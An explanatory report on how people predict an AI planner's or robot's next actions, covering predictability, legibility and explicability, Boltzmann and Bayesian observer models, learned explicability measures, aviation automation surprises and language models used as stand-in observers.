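# Predictability of an AI planner's actions: how people anticipate the next steps of a plan

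## What it means for a plan to be predictable

A planner is a program that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Planners control delivery and household robots, and agents built on language models do a similar job when they work through a long task on a computer. The predictability of a planner's actions is how easily a person who knows the goal can guess the remaining actions. Psychologists, roboticists, planning researchers and people who study aircraft cockpits have all studied predictability, often under different names, which causes much of the confusion in the literature.

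### A robot with three parcels

A delivery robot might work on an office floor whose corridors form a square, 20 metres to a side. The mail room is at one corner, and offices A, B and C are at the other three in clockwise order, so B is diagonally across from the mail room. The robot leaves the mail room with a parcel for each office and must return there after delivering them.

The plan is the sequence of actions the planner chooses, such as A, then B, then C, then home. The cost is the number the planner tries to keep low, which here is the distance travelled. The planner can choose among six orders for visiting the three offices. Going round the square is 80 metres in either direction, and each of the other four orders is 120 metres.

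An observer standing in the corridor watches the robot act and forms expectations about it. The part of the plan that the observer has already seen is the prefix, and a completion is any sequence of further actions that would finish the task from there. If the robot has just delivered to A, it has two possible completions. It can go to B, C and then home, which is 60 metres more, or to C, B and then home, which is 100. Most people would expect it to go to B next. If the robot had gone to B first, both completions (A then C, or C then A) would be 80 metres long, and the observer would have no basis for predicting the next stop.

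An observer predicts a robot's plan from beliefs about the robot, and those beliefs may be wrong. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) distinguishes two models throughout: the robot's own model of the task and the observer's model of the robot. The robot's model includes its available actions, their effects and costs, its starting state and its goal. Suppose there is a ramp between the mail room and A that the robot's wheels cannot climb, and nobody has told the observer about the wheels. The two models then disagree, and when the robot sets off the long way round to A, it looks broken to the observer even though it is taking the lowest-cost route it can. A planner can allow for this only if it has an observer model, meaning its own representation of what the observer believes about it and expects it to do.

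### From goal to action, and from action to goal

People watching someone act can infer the person's next actions from their goal (goal-to-action inference) or their goal from their actions (action-to-goal inference). *'Obsessed with goals'* (Csibra and Gergely, 2007), a psychology paper on how humans interpret actions, illustrates both with a friend in a kitchen. An onlooker who knows that the friend is making coffee can anticipate that she will fetch water, heat it and put coffee into something. If the onlooker doesn't know her goal, they can work out from these actions that she is making coffee. In practice, people alternate between the two inferences. When the onlooker expects her to reach for the instant coffee and she reaches for the tea bags instead, the onlooker concludes that she is making tea, or suspects that she is mistaken about what is in the box.

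An onlooker can't work out someone's next action from their goal, or their goal from their action, on the evidence alone, because too many answers fit. A friend who wants coffee could begin by planting a coffee bush, and a friend who pours water into a cup could be filling the cup, emptying the bottle or measuring the water. The onlooker needs some assumption to narrow the possibilities, and Csibra and Gergely discuss three that people might use. The first is habit, the assumption that an action will have its usual effect. The second is similarity, the assumption that the actor will do what the onlooker would do in her place. The third is efficiency, the assumption that the actor takes the least wasteful route to the goal that the circumstances allow.

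Habit and similarity are weak guides to what a robot will do, because a new robot has no habits that anyone has seen and its body is unlike the observer's. Expecting the actor to be efficient works better, and Csibra and Gergely cite experiments in which infants expected efficiency from robots and even from moving geometric shapes. But an observer who does not know what constrains the actor will predict the wrong action with some confidence.

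Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, define two properties of robot arm motion, each based on an inference that an observer makes. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it early and with confidence. The two properties can conflict when two possible targets lie close together. If a hand reaches straight for a green object beside a red one, its motion is predictable, but for much of the way it could be heading for either object. Swinging wide of the red object would reveal the target early, but few people would have predicted that path. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this to the handwriting in a diary, where friends would expect the writer's everyday scrawl and be surprised by careful, readable script.

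The same paper also shows that observers can differ in what they expect. In an online experiment, participants rated the straight reach as closer to their expectations when a dot on a screen or a human arm made it, but not when the robot was HERB, a two-armed machine on a mobile base. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five novices how HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the neighbouring object, one expected the arm to move one joint at a time, and one imagined HERB grasping the bottle from above. Five people are too few to show how expectations are distributed, but their answers suffice to show that people don't all have the same idea of what is efficient for a robot.

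### Predictable, legible, explicable

Explicability is how well a plan fits what an observer expects of the planner. The concept was introduced in task planning, where a planner picks among discrete actions such as "deliver to A" instead of shaping a movement. Like predictability, it assumes that the observer has a goal in mind for the robot and infers actions from that goal, but the observer uses the inferred actions to judge the plan rather than to forecast it. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2019) relates these properties in a taxonomy that much of the planning literature can be mapped onto.

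| Property | Does the observer know the goal? | What the observer works out | On the office floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Yes | The actions still to come (goal to action) | After A, will it go to B or to C? |
| Legibility | No | The goal (action to goal) | It has one parcel. Whose is it? |
| Explicability | Yes | Whether the plan is one they would have expected (goal to action, as a check) | Why is it going the long way round to A? |

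Chakraborti and colleagues explain the differences with three drawings of a robot on a grid. The robot moves from cell to cell and cannot go backwards, and the observer expects it to take a shortest route.

The drawing for legibility shows three possible goals, and the observer does not know which is the real one. On one route, the first action reveals the real goal. Another route starts with actions that fit all three goals, so the observer has to wait to learn which is real.

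The drawing for explicability shows two routes to a single goal, which the observer knows. One route is direct. The other is a detour, which may be the better plan for the robot because an arm sticks out of its body and might hit the wall on the direct route. The observer's model does not include that problem, so the detour looks to the observer like just a longer way to the same place.

The drawing for predictability again has one known goal, with several equally short routes to it. After the first action of one route, only one shortest way to the goal remains, so the observer can predict the rest. After the first action of the other routes, two shortest ways remain, and the observer cannot tell which it will be until after the second step. Every route in the drawing is explicable, because none is longer than necessary. A plan can therefore be explicable but unpredictable when other plans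 also fit the observer's expectations. The parcel robot has this problem before it leaves the mail room. Both ways round the square are 80 metres long and neither would surprise anyone, so the occupant of office C cannot tell whether their parcel will arrive first or last.

The explicability drawing shows the opposite combination. After the first step of its detour, the robot cannot turn back and has only one route left to the goal. The observer can then predict every remaining step, though the plan as a whole still makes no sense to them. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2018) defines t-predictability as the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions guesses all the rest. This measure allows for such plans because it does not require the first t actions to look sensible.

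The detour is predictable only if the observer responds to the odd first step by keeping the goal fixed and looking for the best route from the new cell. Someone who held strictly to the belief that the robot takes shortest routes would have no plan left that fits what they have seen, and so could make no prediction. Many people would probably keep the goal fixed after one strange step, but after several they may decide that the robot is doing something else altogether. In Dragan and Srinivasa's user study, that belief became more common as reaching motions strayed further from the expected path.

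How to score the ambiguity is a separate choice. Sreedharan and colleagues make predictability inversely proportional to the number of completions that the observer's model allows. By that measure, the parcel robot is as predictable after visiting A as after visiting B, because two completions remain in each case. But after A one completion is 40 metres shorter than the other, while after B they are the same length. Counting only the shortest completions distinguishes the two cases, but treats a completion one metre longer than the best as impossible. Using probabilities avoids both problems. Fisac and colleagues calculate them with the Boltzmann model, which assumes that the observer considers less efficient plans exponentially less likely.

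### Judgements that change along the way

A plan can look more or less sensible as an observer sees more of it. Csibra and Gergely describe a friend who pours fresh coffee from one cup into another, washes the first cup, pours the coffee back, washes the second cup, and keeps repeating this. Each action is familiar, but the sequence looks absurd until the coffee turns out to be cool enough to drink.

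A plan can also become less predictable as it unfolds. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which this happens within four actions. An observer watches a rover that has to put a resource into a storage area and observe two marked locations. The rover drives to a resource and loads it, as the observer expected. The storage area is close by, so the observer now expects a delivery. Instead the rover moves to a different cell. This surprises the observer, but the move could be a step towards observing one of the marked locations. Then the rover drives back to the cell it just left, and the observer gives up trying to make sense of its actions, because it seems to be going back and forth for no reason.

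Chakraborti and colleagues give two causes for such swings. First, people are imperfect planners, so an observer may need to see several steps before recognizing that a strange start was part of a sensible plan. Second, each action can change the observer's model of the robot. Someone who has watched the parcel robot avoid the ramp three mornings in a row may well conclude that it cannot climb, and from then on expect it to take the long way round.

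It matters when a person judges the plan. Someone who reads a complete plan, either on a screen before approving it or in a log afterwards, can ask whether it is explicable but has nothing left to predict. Someone working beside the robot cares mostly about the next few steps and may forgive an odd beginning. Before the first action, the observer has no prefix to go on and can rely only on what they would expect of the robot anyway. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore hold that a plan that is predictable at that point must also be explicable.

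### The same words in other papers

Authors define "explicability", "legibility" and "predictability" differently, sometimes in contradictory ways. Zhang and colleagues asked people to label each action of a plan with the task it seemed to serve. In their work, explicability depends on how many actions get a label, and predictability on how often people name the next task correctly. They also treat their "predictability" as the counterpart of "legibility" in earlier work on robot motion, which nearly reverses the distinction that Dragan and Srinivasa drew. Chakraborti and colleagues object, reasonably, that people can label a plan's actions without having expected the plan.

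"Legibility" has the least fixed meaning of these terms. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, use it only in relation to the goal. Sreedharan and colleagues extend it to any part of the robot's model that the observer is unsure about. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026), it means whether a person correctly interprets an explicit message from the robot.

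Definitions of "predictability" vary less. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) ties it to guessing the rest of a plan from its first steps. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, ask whether someone who knows the task and the surroundings can anticipate the robot's motion. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) equates the most predictable path with the most efficient one. This works for an arm reaching across an empty table, where there is one shortest path, but on the square office floor two plans are equally efficient, so an observer still can't tell which one to expect.

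In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024) found no agreed definition of "transparency". Some authors use it to mean predictability, others legibility, and others the offering of explanations. The team suspected that laypeople might not separate legibility from predictability, since a person who understands something tends to feel that it is predictable too. When they built a questionnaire with 1,223 participants, the answers fell into separate but correlated factors for illegibility, explainability and predictability. Ordinary users therefore seem to distinguish these ideas, but less sharply than the definitions do. From here on, this report uses the terms as defined in the table above, whichever word a given author prefers.

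### Automation surprises

Some of the best-studied failures of prediction come from airliners. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report for NASA, Woods and Sarter (1998) collected the questions that pilots asked about their automated flight systems: what is it doing now, what will it do next, how did I get into this mode? An automation surprise occurs when the system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. The problem starts earlier, when what the crew expects the system to do no longer matches what it is set up to do, perhaps because someone entered a wrong setting or the system changed mode by itself.

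Crews generally did not notice the drift by looking at their displays. They noticed it when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun descending, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then there might be little time to recover. In both examples the crew knew the goal but had the next action wrong, so this was a failure of predictability, not legibility. Woods and Sarter found the danger greatest when the automation acts without fresh instructions, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. A planner is meant to act without fresh instructions, so the remaining ways to reduce the danger are to improve users' understanding of it and the feedback it gives them.

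In practice, the mismatch is usually less dramatic. Pagliarani and colleagues mention an assistive arm that may be about to hand over a cup or set it down, and a mobile robot that may or may not give way. They add that even when the goal is clear, abrupt replanning or jittery movement can surprise people.

### What a designer has to decide

How predictable a plan is depends first on what the observer knows. A receptionist who loaded the parcels knows the goal, but a visitor in the corridor does not, and has probably never heard about the wheels and the ramp either. Telling people such things is sometimes easier than planning around their ignorance.

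What a person has to guess about a planner's actions depends on whether they already know its goal. Fisac and colleagues describe a household robot that picks up a knife while it and a person are cooking dinner together. If the person doesn't know what the knife is for, the robot's actions should make it clear that it is going to slice vegetables. If the person does know, the useful thing to guess is the order in which the robot will cut the vegetables.

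How early a person must predict the robot's route correctly depends on what they will do with the prediction. If the occupant of office C only wants to be at the desk when the parcel arrives, seeing which way the robot turns out of the mail room is soon enough. Using that turn as a signal doesn't make the trip longer, because both directions are equally short. If the occupant has to decide before the robot leaves, its movement can't help, but a fixed habit of going clockwise or a message on a screen would.

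Revealing the robot's destination earlier can require a longer route. Suppose the robot carries a single parcel, for B, and the people in A and B both wonder whose it is. If it goes clockwise, it passes A's door, and for the first 20 metres neither of them can tell. If it goes anticlockwise, its first turn all but rules out A. On a perfect square the two routes are the same length, but if the anticlockwise one were 10 metres longer, the robot would have to travel those extra 10 metres to let A and B know one corridor sooner. Persiani and Hellström found a similar trade-off between legibility and efficiency in several standard planning problems. The trade-off varied between problems, and they had to add an explicit factor to balance the two.

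## Modelling what a person expects the planner to do

To choose actions that people can anticipate, a planner needs an estimate of what they expect. If people's beliefs about the robot are clear enough to write down, a designer can express them as a second planning problem and solve it with an ordinary planner. Otherwise, the designer has to collect people's reactions to sample plans and fit a statistical model to the reactions.

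### Writing the beliefs down

Planning researchers usually describe a task in PDDL, the standard language for classical planning problems. A PDDL description lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions (what must be true before the robot can take it), effects and a cost. An observer model can take the same form, with the observer's beliefs in place of the facts. For a visitor who has never heard about the parcel robot's wheels, the model would include an action for driving up the ramp.

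In factories and households, people often share a clear idea of how a job should go, and the designer can start from that, but elsewhere the designer has to ask people what they expect. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, put eight questions about a self-driving car to 20 people with driving licences. Sixteen agreed that the car should keep to the centre of its lane unless it is changing lanes. The modeller turned this into a precondition in the observer model, so the car cannot accelerate or slow down while it is edging sideways.

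A planner that solves this second problem produces the plans the observer would expect. The robot still needs its own model because, as Kulkarni and colleagues point out, the expected plans may be very inefficient for the robot or impossible, like the drive up the ramp.

### From costs to probabilities

A list of expected plans leaves open how strongly the observer expects each one. The Boltzmann model fills the gap using only the costs:

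$$P(\text{plan}) \propto e^{-\beta \times \text{cost}}$$

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the planner computes the exponential for every plan that reaches the goal and divides each by the total. Once the observer has seen a prefix, the planner keeps only the plans that begin with it and divides each of their exponentials by the new total.

Beta, the rationality coefficient, sets how strongly the observer expects low-cost plans. When beta is zero, all plans are equally likely. When beta is very large, the lowest-cost plan has nearly all the probability, or shares it with any plans that tie for lowest cost. For example, if the only two plans cost 5.0 and 5.2, the lower-cost plan has a probability of 0.55 at a beta of 1 and 0.73 at a beta of 5.

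Only the difference in cost matters, so plans costing 500.0 and 500.2 get the same probabilities as plans costing 5.0 and 5.2. This assumption may not hold for people, since someone who notices an extra 20 centimetres on a five-metre route may not notice it on a route of half a kilometre. Beta also depends on the unit of cost. If a designer switches from metres to centimetres, every cost is multiplied by 100, so beta must be divided by 100 to keep the probabilities the same. A value copied from another robot is therefore meaningful only if both robots measure cost on the same scale.

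If beta is 0.05 per metre for the parcel robot, then after the delivery to A the observer assigns a probability of 0.88 to the completion through B, which is 40 metres shorter than the other. If the robot goes to B first, the two completions are the same length, so each has a probability of 0.5 at any beta.

### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason about actions in roughly this way. Inverse planning means working backwards from what an agent did to the goal that would have led it to do so. For each possible goal, the observer asks how likely a nearly rational agent would be to take the actions seen so far. Bayes' rule combines the answer with how plausible the goal was to begin with:

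$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

To predict what comes next, the observer averages over the goals that are still in play:

$$P(\text{next actions} \mid \text{actions}) = \sum_{\text{goal}} P(\text{next actions} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions})$$

For an observer who already knows the goal, the sum has a single term, and the calculation reduces to predicting actions from a goal.

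Baker and colleagues applied beta to single moves instead of whole plans. In their mazes, an agent on any square could stay put or step in one of eight directions. Straight steps carried a penalty of 1 and diagonal steps a penalty of the square root of 2. The agent usually took the step that began the route to its goal with the lowest total penalty, and beta set how often it did something else.

Participants from a pool at MIT watched animated dots move through mazes with walls and marked goals. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens. In the first experiment, participants rated the alien's likely goal before its path was complete. In the second, they saw a longer path and then judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In the third, they saw complete paths and rated which of two new paths the same alien would take from a different starting place.

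Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with four models. The first allowed a single fixed goal, the second let the goal change along the way, and the third allowed a subgoal, a place to visit before the final goal. The fourth was a rule of thumb that used only the most recent move. The table gives the correlation between each model and participants' judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

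| Experiment | Participants | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Most recent move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, as the path unfolds | 16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Goal, looking back | 16 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Future path | 23 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment, because an agent on its way to a goal is usually heading towards it. It failed where the last few moves were ambiguous but the earlier ones were not. In some mazes the wall had a gap. If an alien walked round the wall instead of through the gap, participants thought it less likely to be heading for the goal just behind the wall, since it could have taken a direct route there. When the wall was solid, they did not draw this inference from the same path. People were comparing the path with alternatives the agent had not taken, as the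 Boltzmann model also does.

The third experiment is the most relevant to predictability because participants judged future actions. The fixed-goal model failed because it always predicted the direct path. Participants expected a detour if they had seen the alien make one before, and more strongly if the detour was long or if the alien had passed through the same spot from several starting places. Someone who sees the parcel robot pass the charging point on its way to every office will likewise expect it to go there again, even if nobody has said that charging is part of the job. So an observer model that contains only the official goal can be wrong about what people expect after watching the robot for a week. The evidence is limited because participants chose between two paths that the experimenters had drawn, which is easier than producing a forecast, and they saw the maze from above, so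 very little was hidden from them.

The fitted value of beta also varied. For the best model in each experiment, it was 2.0 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 5.0 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that the second experiment's instructions, which mentioned that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go, may have led people to assume a more erratic agent. The task was also harder. In the third experiment the paths were cleaner, and any beta of 2 or more fitted well. A designer therefore has to estimate beta for the particular people and task, though a rough estimate is sometimes enough.

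### Whose model of the robot

The costs in the Boltzmann formula must be the ones the observer believes in. Suppose the parcel robot has one parcel, for A. The direct route, up the ramp, is 20 metres, and the route round the other three sides of the square is 60 metres. In the robot's own model the ramp is impassable, so the long route has a probability of 1. A planner that used this model to estimate the observer's expectations would predict that the long route would surprise nobody. But a visitor who doesn't know that the robot's wheels can't climb the ramp, and whose beta is 0.1 per metre, gives the long route a probability of 0.02.

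The planner has to reason about what the observer thinks it is like, which Persiani and Hellström call a second-order theory of mind. The observer may overestimate the planner's abilities or overlook some of them. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a self-driving car that changes lanes with sharp, precisely calculated moves. Those moves may be the best available given the car's sensors and steering, but a passenger who assumes the car has only a human driver's abilities will think it reckless. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) treats the difference between the robot's model and the user's expectations as a distance that can be reduced by changing the robot's behaviour or by giving an explanation.

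### When none of the observer's explanations fits

A visitor who sees the robot set off the wrong way may find the route improbable and also conclude that they have misunderstood the robot. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) includes this possibility in its observer model. The observer has several models of the robot, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as the robot acts. An extra hypothesis, M₀, is that none of these models is correct. Under M₀, every behaviour has the same small likelihood, as if the robot were acting at random. M₀ starts with a lower probability than the other models. Its probability falls when the robot acts sensibly, because at least one of the other models predicts the action much better, and rises when the robot does something that all the other models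 make very unlikely.

Explicability after a given prefix is the probability left for the explicit models:

$$E(\text{prefix}) \propto \sum_{M \neq M_0} P(M \mid \text{prefix}) = 1 - P(M_0 \mid \text{prefix})$$

Predictability is the probability that the observer gives to the completion the robot is really going to carry out, summed over all the models including M₀:

$$P(\text{completion} \mid \text{prefix}) \propto \sum_{M} P(\text{completion} \mid \text{prefix}, M) \times P(M)$$

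The weight P(M) must be the probability of the model after the observer has seen the prefix, as in the corresponding formula from Baker and colleagues. Using the starting probabilities would imply that the observer learned nothing from watching.

In the ramp example, suppose the visitor initially assigns a probability of 0.95 to the ordinary model, in which the robot can climb, and 0.05 to M₀. If only the two routes are possible, M₀ gives each a likelihood of 0.5. When the robot takes the ramp, the probability of M₀ falls to about 0.03. When it takes the long way, the probability of M₀ rises to 0.59 and explicability drops from 0.95 to 0.41. After this single odd choice, the visitor thinks it more likely than not that they don't understand the robot.

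Predictability also falls when the observer loses confidence in the explicit models. Sreedharan and colleagues expect M₀ to have less influence here because it gives every completion the same probability. M₀ doesn't change how the observer ranks the completions, but it does change their probabilities. Suppose that M₀ has a weight of 0.6, two completions remain, and the explicit model gives one of them a probability of 1. That completion then has a total probability of 0.7, with 0.4 from the explicit model and 0.3 from M₀. With more completions left, M₀ adds less to each, and the total falls towards 0.4. Fisac and colleagues' t-predictability is the special case in which the observer has one explicit model, the correct one, and M₀ starts with a weight of zero, so the observer never doubts that model whatever the robot does.

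Because the predictability formula sums over models, an observer can sometimes predict the next steps without knowing the goal. Sreedharan and colleagues describe an office robot that may be delivering coffee or mail. If its first steps lead to a corridor that is the best way onward for both errands, the observer can predict that it will take the corridor, even though it could be on either errand.

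Explicability in this framework also depends on how many better plans the robot has passed over. At a beta of 5, a plan with a cost of 5.2 has a probability of 0.27 when the only alternative has a cost of 5.0, and of less than 0.04 when there are ten such alternatives. A measure based only on the distance to the nearest expected plan would produce the same score in both cases. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that people should be more surprised in the second case. This seems plausible, but they leave testing it to future user studies. They also assume that the observer doesn't suspect the robot of taking the observer's expectations into account. An observer who does suspect this may excuse an odd route as an attempt to communicate.

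### Learning expectations from labels

Designers often cannot reliably write down what people believe about a robot, and people may not describe the robot in terms of preconditions and effects at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore learned people's interpretations directly instead of modelling the observer. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues call this approach model-free and treat the learned labels as a proxy for the person's mental model.

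Zhang and colleagues assumed that people understand a plan as a series of broad tasks. For the rover described earlier, the tasks are COLLECT, STORE and OBSERVE. A person watches the plan one action at a time and gives each action two labels, one for the task it seems to serve and one for the task they expect next. Either label can be empty. These are the labels for the rover's opening moves:

| Rover's action | Task it serves | Task expected next |
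|---|---|---|
| (Before the first action) | START | COLLECT |
| Drives to the resource | COLLECT | STORE |
| Loads it | COLLECT | STORE |
| Drives to another cell | OBSERVE | STORE |
| Drives back | None | None |

The explicability score is the share of actions for which the person could name a task. On their own, these four actions score 3 out of 4, or 0.75. The predictability score is the share of rows in which the person gave the action exactly one task and correctly named the next different task. A row also counts if nothing remained to predict. Only the top row qualifies, so the score is 1 out of 5, or 0.2. The person expected STORE after COLLECT and got OBSERVE, then expected STORE again and got an action that made no sense.

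The rover's third action supports Chakraborti and colleagues' objection that people can label an action they did not expect. It counts as fully explicable, although the person had predicted STORE. The second column of labels does record the surprise, since the failed prediction lowers the predictability score. But that column records predictions of tasks, not actions. The labels don't specify which resource the rover will fetch or by which route, so someone could predict every next task correctly without knowing either. Similarly, someone in the office could predict "a delivery" each time without knowing who would receive it.

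Zhang and colleagues trained a conditional random field to label new plans. This statistical model labels a whole sequence together, so the label for one action can depend on those of its neighbours. The model receives a description of each action and of the state of the world after it. It can also use how the robot moves or its distance from the person, if the designer has that data. A planner can then estimate both scores for a plan that no person has seen.

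The first evaluation was a simulation in which written rules, rather than people, supplied the labels. The rover moved on a grid of 16 cells and had to visit places the imagined observer didn't know about. These hidden errands made its route look erratic. After training on 1,000 labelled plans with up to three hidden errands, the model estimated scores for 100 new plans at each of six levels, the highest allowing up to six errands. Its estimates generally fell between 50% and 150% of the true score. This is a loose fit, since a plan with a true score of 0.6 might get anything from 0.3 to 0.9. More hidden errands did not make the estimates much worse, which is encouraging because these errands are the difference between the observer's model and the robot's.

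Rough estimates can still be good enough to choose between plans. For each of 50 goals at each level, Zhang and colleagues generated 20 candidate plans and compared the one the model ranked highest with one picked at random. The top-ranked plans were significantly more explicable at every level except the lowest, but the difference in predictability was significant at only three of the six levels. When the team added the predictability estimate to a standard planner's search, average plan lengths rose from 22–24 steps to 23–26. The resulting plans were more explicable and more predictable, as judged by the same rules that had supplied the training labels.

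The second evaluation used people and a physical robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and harder for the robot to lift, but looked just like the light ones. The optimal plan was therefore sometimes a longer one that avoided lifting a heavy block, for no reason an onlooker could see. Zhang and colleagues trained the labelling model on 23 problems, which they expanded to about 15,000 samples by renaming the blocks. Thirteen people then watched videos of the robot solving eight new problems, all selected because the optimal plan was likely to puzzle people. They could assign a task to 97.3% of the actions in the plans made with the learned model, and to 77.8% in the optimal plans. Their average ratings for how comprehensible the plans were, on a scale from 1 to 10, were 9.65 and 6.92 respectively.

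This is good evidence that learned labels can help a planner avoid baffling people in a narrow domain. It isn't evidence about prediction, because the only label was "building tower" and there was never a different next task to predict. Zhang and colleagues tested the predictability score only against rules.

### Learning from the distance between plans

The drivers' questionnaire gave Kulkarni and colleagues an explicit observer model, but not a way to tell how far a robot could stray from the expected plan before people objected. They learned this from ratings, using three measures of the distance between the robot's plan and the closest plan that the observer model would produce:

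- Action distance compares the sets of actions in the two plans and ignores their order.
- Causal link distance compares the ways in which one action sets up the next.
- State sequence distance compares the situations the two plans pass through, step by step.

One of their examples shows why a single measure is not enough. A car that edges left three times and then switches on its left indicator takes the same actions as a car that indicates first, so the action distance between the two plans is zero. Yet only the first plan would alarm a passenger. The state sequence distance distinguishes the plans because the indicator is off during the manoeuvre only in the first.

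The 20 drivers watched simulations of 40 plans and marked each action as explicable or not. Each plan's score was the share of its actions marked explicable, and Kulkarni and colleagues used regression to predict the scores from the three distances. The best method they tried, a random forest (an average over many decision trees), accounted for 90% of the variation in scores for the car and 75% for a delivery robot. A simple linear method accounted for only 54% and 31%, so people's ratings did not change in a straight line with distance. The training sets were small, with 159 ratings for the car and 40 samples for the delivery robot.

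A better test of the learned measure is to ask new people whether they prefer the plans it favoured. Ten people scored those plans higher than the most efficient ones in all 13 new driving problems, including seven where the favoured plan was less efficient. In the delivery study, the most efficient plan often put a drink and an electronic device on the same tray, while the favoured plan used separate trips in case the drink spilled. Nine people rated the separate trips higher.

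The work described so far concerns explicability. The observer model could also help with predictability if the designer applied the Boltzmann formula to its plans, but Kulkarni and colleagues did not test this.

### Crowds and individuals

An observer model built from many people's answers may describe none of them well. Kulkarni and colleagues put the majority's answer to each question into the model, but left out two questions on which opinion was divided, one about indicators when the car swerves and one about giving room to a parked emergency vehicle. On each of the remaining six, between none and five of the 20 drivers disagreed with the majority, for a total of 19 dissenting answers. The published totals don't show how those answers were distributed. Only one driver held all six majority views if 19 different drivers dissented once each, while 15 did if the same five drivers gave all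 the dissenting answers. The model is therefore wrong about at least a quarter of the drivers.

The same caution applies to the high correlations in the maze experiments. Baker and colleagues averaged participants' ratings before comparing them with the models, so a model could match the average without matching any individual. If half the staff firmly expect the parcel robot to go clockwise and half firmly expect it to go counterclockwise, the average rating is 0.5 for each direction, the same as if everyone were undecided. The average may be the best a designer can do for a robot that serves the public, but a robot that works beside one person every day could learn what that person expects.

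### People who look only a step ahead

People also have limited foresight, which the Boltzmann model handles badly. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that a low beta can represent an observer who has trouble telling apart plans of similar cost. This accounts for an observer's uncertainty, but not for short-sighted people who may be quite sure of the wrong plan.

For example, the parcel robot might be standing in a straight corridor with parcels for offices 3 metres and 9 metres to its right and one 4 metres to its left, free to stop wherever it finishes. The best plan starts with the office on the left and takes 17 metres, while starting with the nearest office takes at least 22. Someone who thinks only about the next stop will expect the robot to turn right. The Boltzmann model can't represent an observer who is confident of this. When beta is above about 0.17 per metre, turning left is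 the likelier first move. Below that, turning right is likelier, but only because four of the six possible delivery orders begin that way, and its probability never exceeds two thirds.

The rules that labelled the simulated rover plans come closer to this kind of observer. Under these rules, the expected next task was whichever target would be nearest once the rover had finished the current one. A designer could build a similar observer model by letting the planner look only one or two steps ahead when it predicts what the person expects. Learning from labels has an advantage when people provide them, because the training data then include their short-sighted predictions, but the labels in the rover simulation did not come from people.

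### Language models as stand-in observers

Collecting people's labels takes time, while a language model can label a plan in seconds. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this idea with the September 2023 version of GPT-4. They wrote 20 short descriptions of robots at work and asked it whether a human observer would find the behaviour explicable, legible, predictable or, in some cases, deliberately obscure. A hundred people answered the same questions, and GPT-4's answers were statistically indistinguishable from theirs.

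Verma and colleagues then changed the descriptions. In one version, they added that the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the correct answer. GPT-4 gave that answer in only one of the 20 cases. The team tested one of the situations on 20 people, using a video in which the robot was blurred, and 75% answered correctly. Given the video, a version of GPT-4 that could process images produced a response saying the robot wasn't visible, but still got the question wrong. GPT-4 seems to have matched a familiar description to a familiar answer without working out what the observer knew. Models have improved greatly since, so the score is out of date, but the test is still worth running on any model before using it in place of people.

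Probabilities also make a better forecast than a yes-or-no verdict. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a way to get them. The prompt gives the beliefs, desires and situation of a character called Jason and asks which container he would open. The probabilities that GPT-4o assigns to the possible next words, such as "box" and "basket", are treated as its forecast of his action. The experiment covered all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and situations to test whether the forecasts changed as they should. The paper concludes that GPT-4o, which was an old model by 2026, lacks core features of theory of mind.

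Other researchers use a language model to generate the hypotheses and likelihoods for inverse planning, and ordinary code to do the calculation. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the language model proposes what an agent might prefer and how likely each action would be under each preference, and the code uses Bayes' rule to infer the agent's preferences from its actions. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a similar method, but with the robot as the observer. The language model predicts what a human partner would do under each candidate goal, and the robot compares these predictions with what the partner did.

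Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) went furthest in this direction in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*. Their language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the instructions given to human participants and writes a PDDL model of the environment and a description of what the agent might want and believe. A separate program then does inverse planning with a Boltzmann model of the agent's choices. In some tests, a player had to collect keys to reach a gem, and only the written rules changed. Depending on the rules, a key could open one door or every door of its colour, so the same movement on the screen called for different interpretations.

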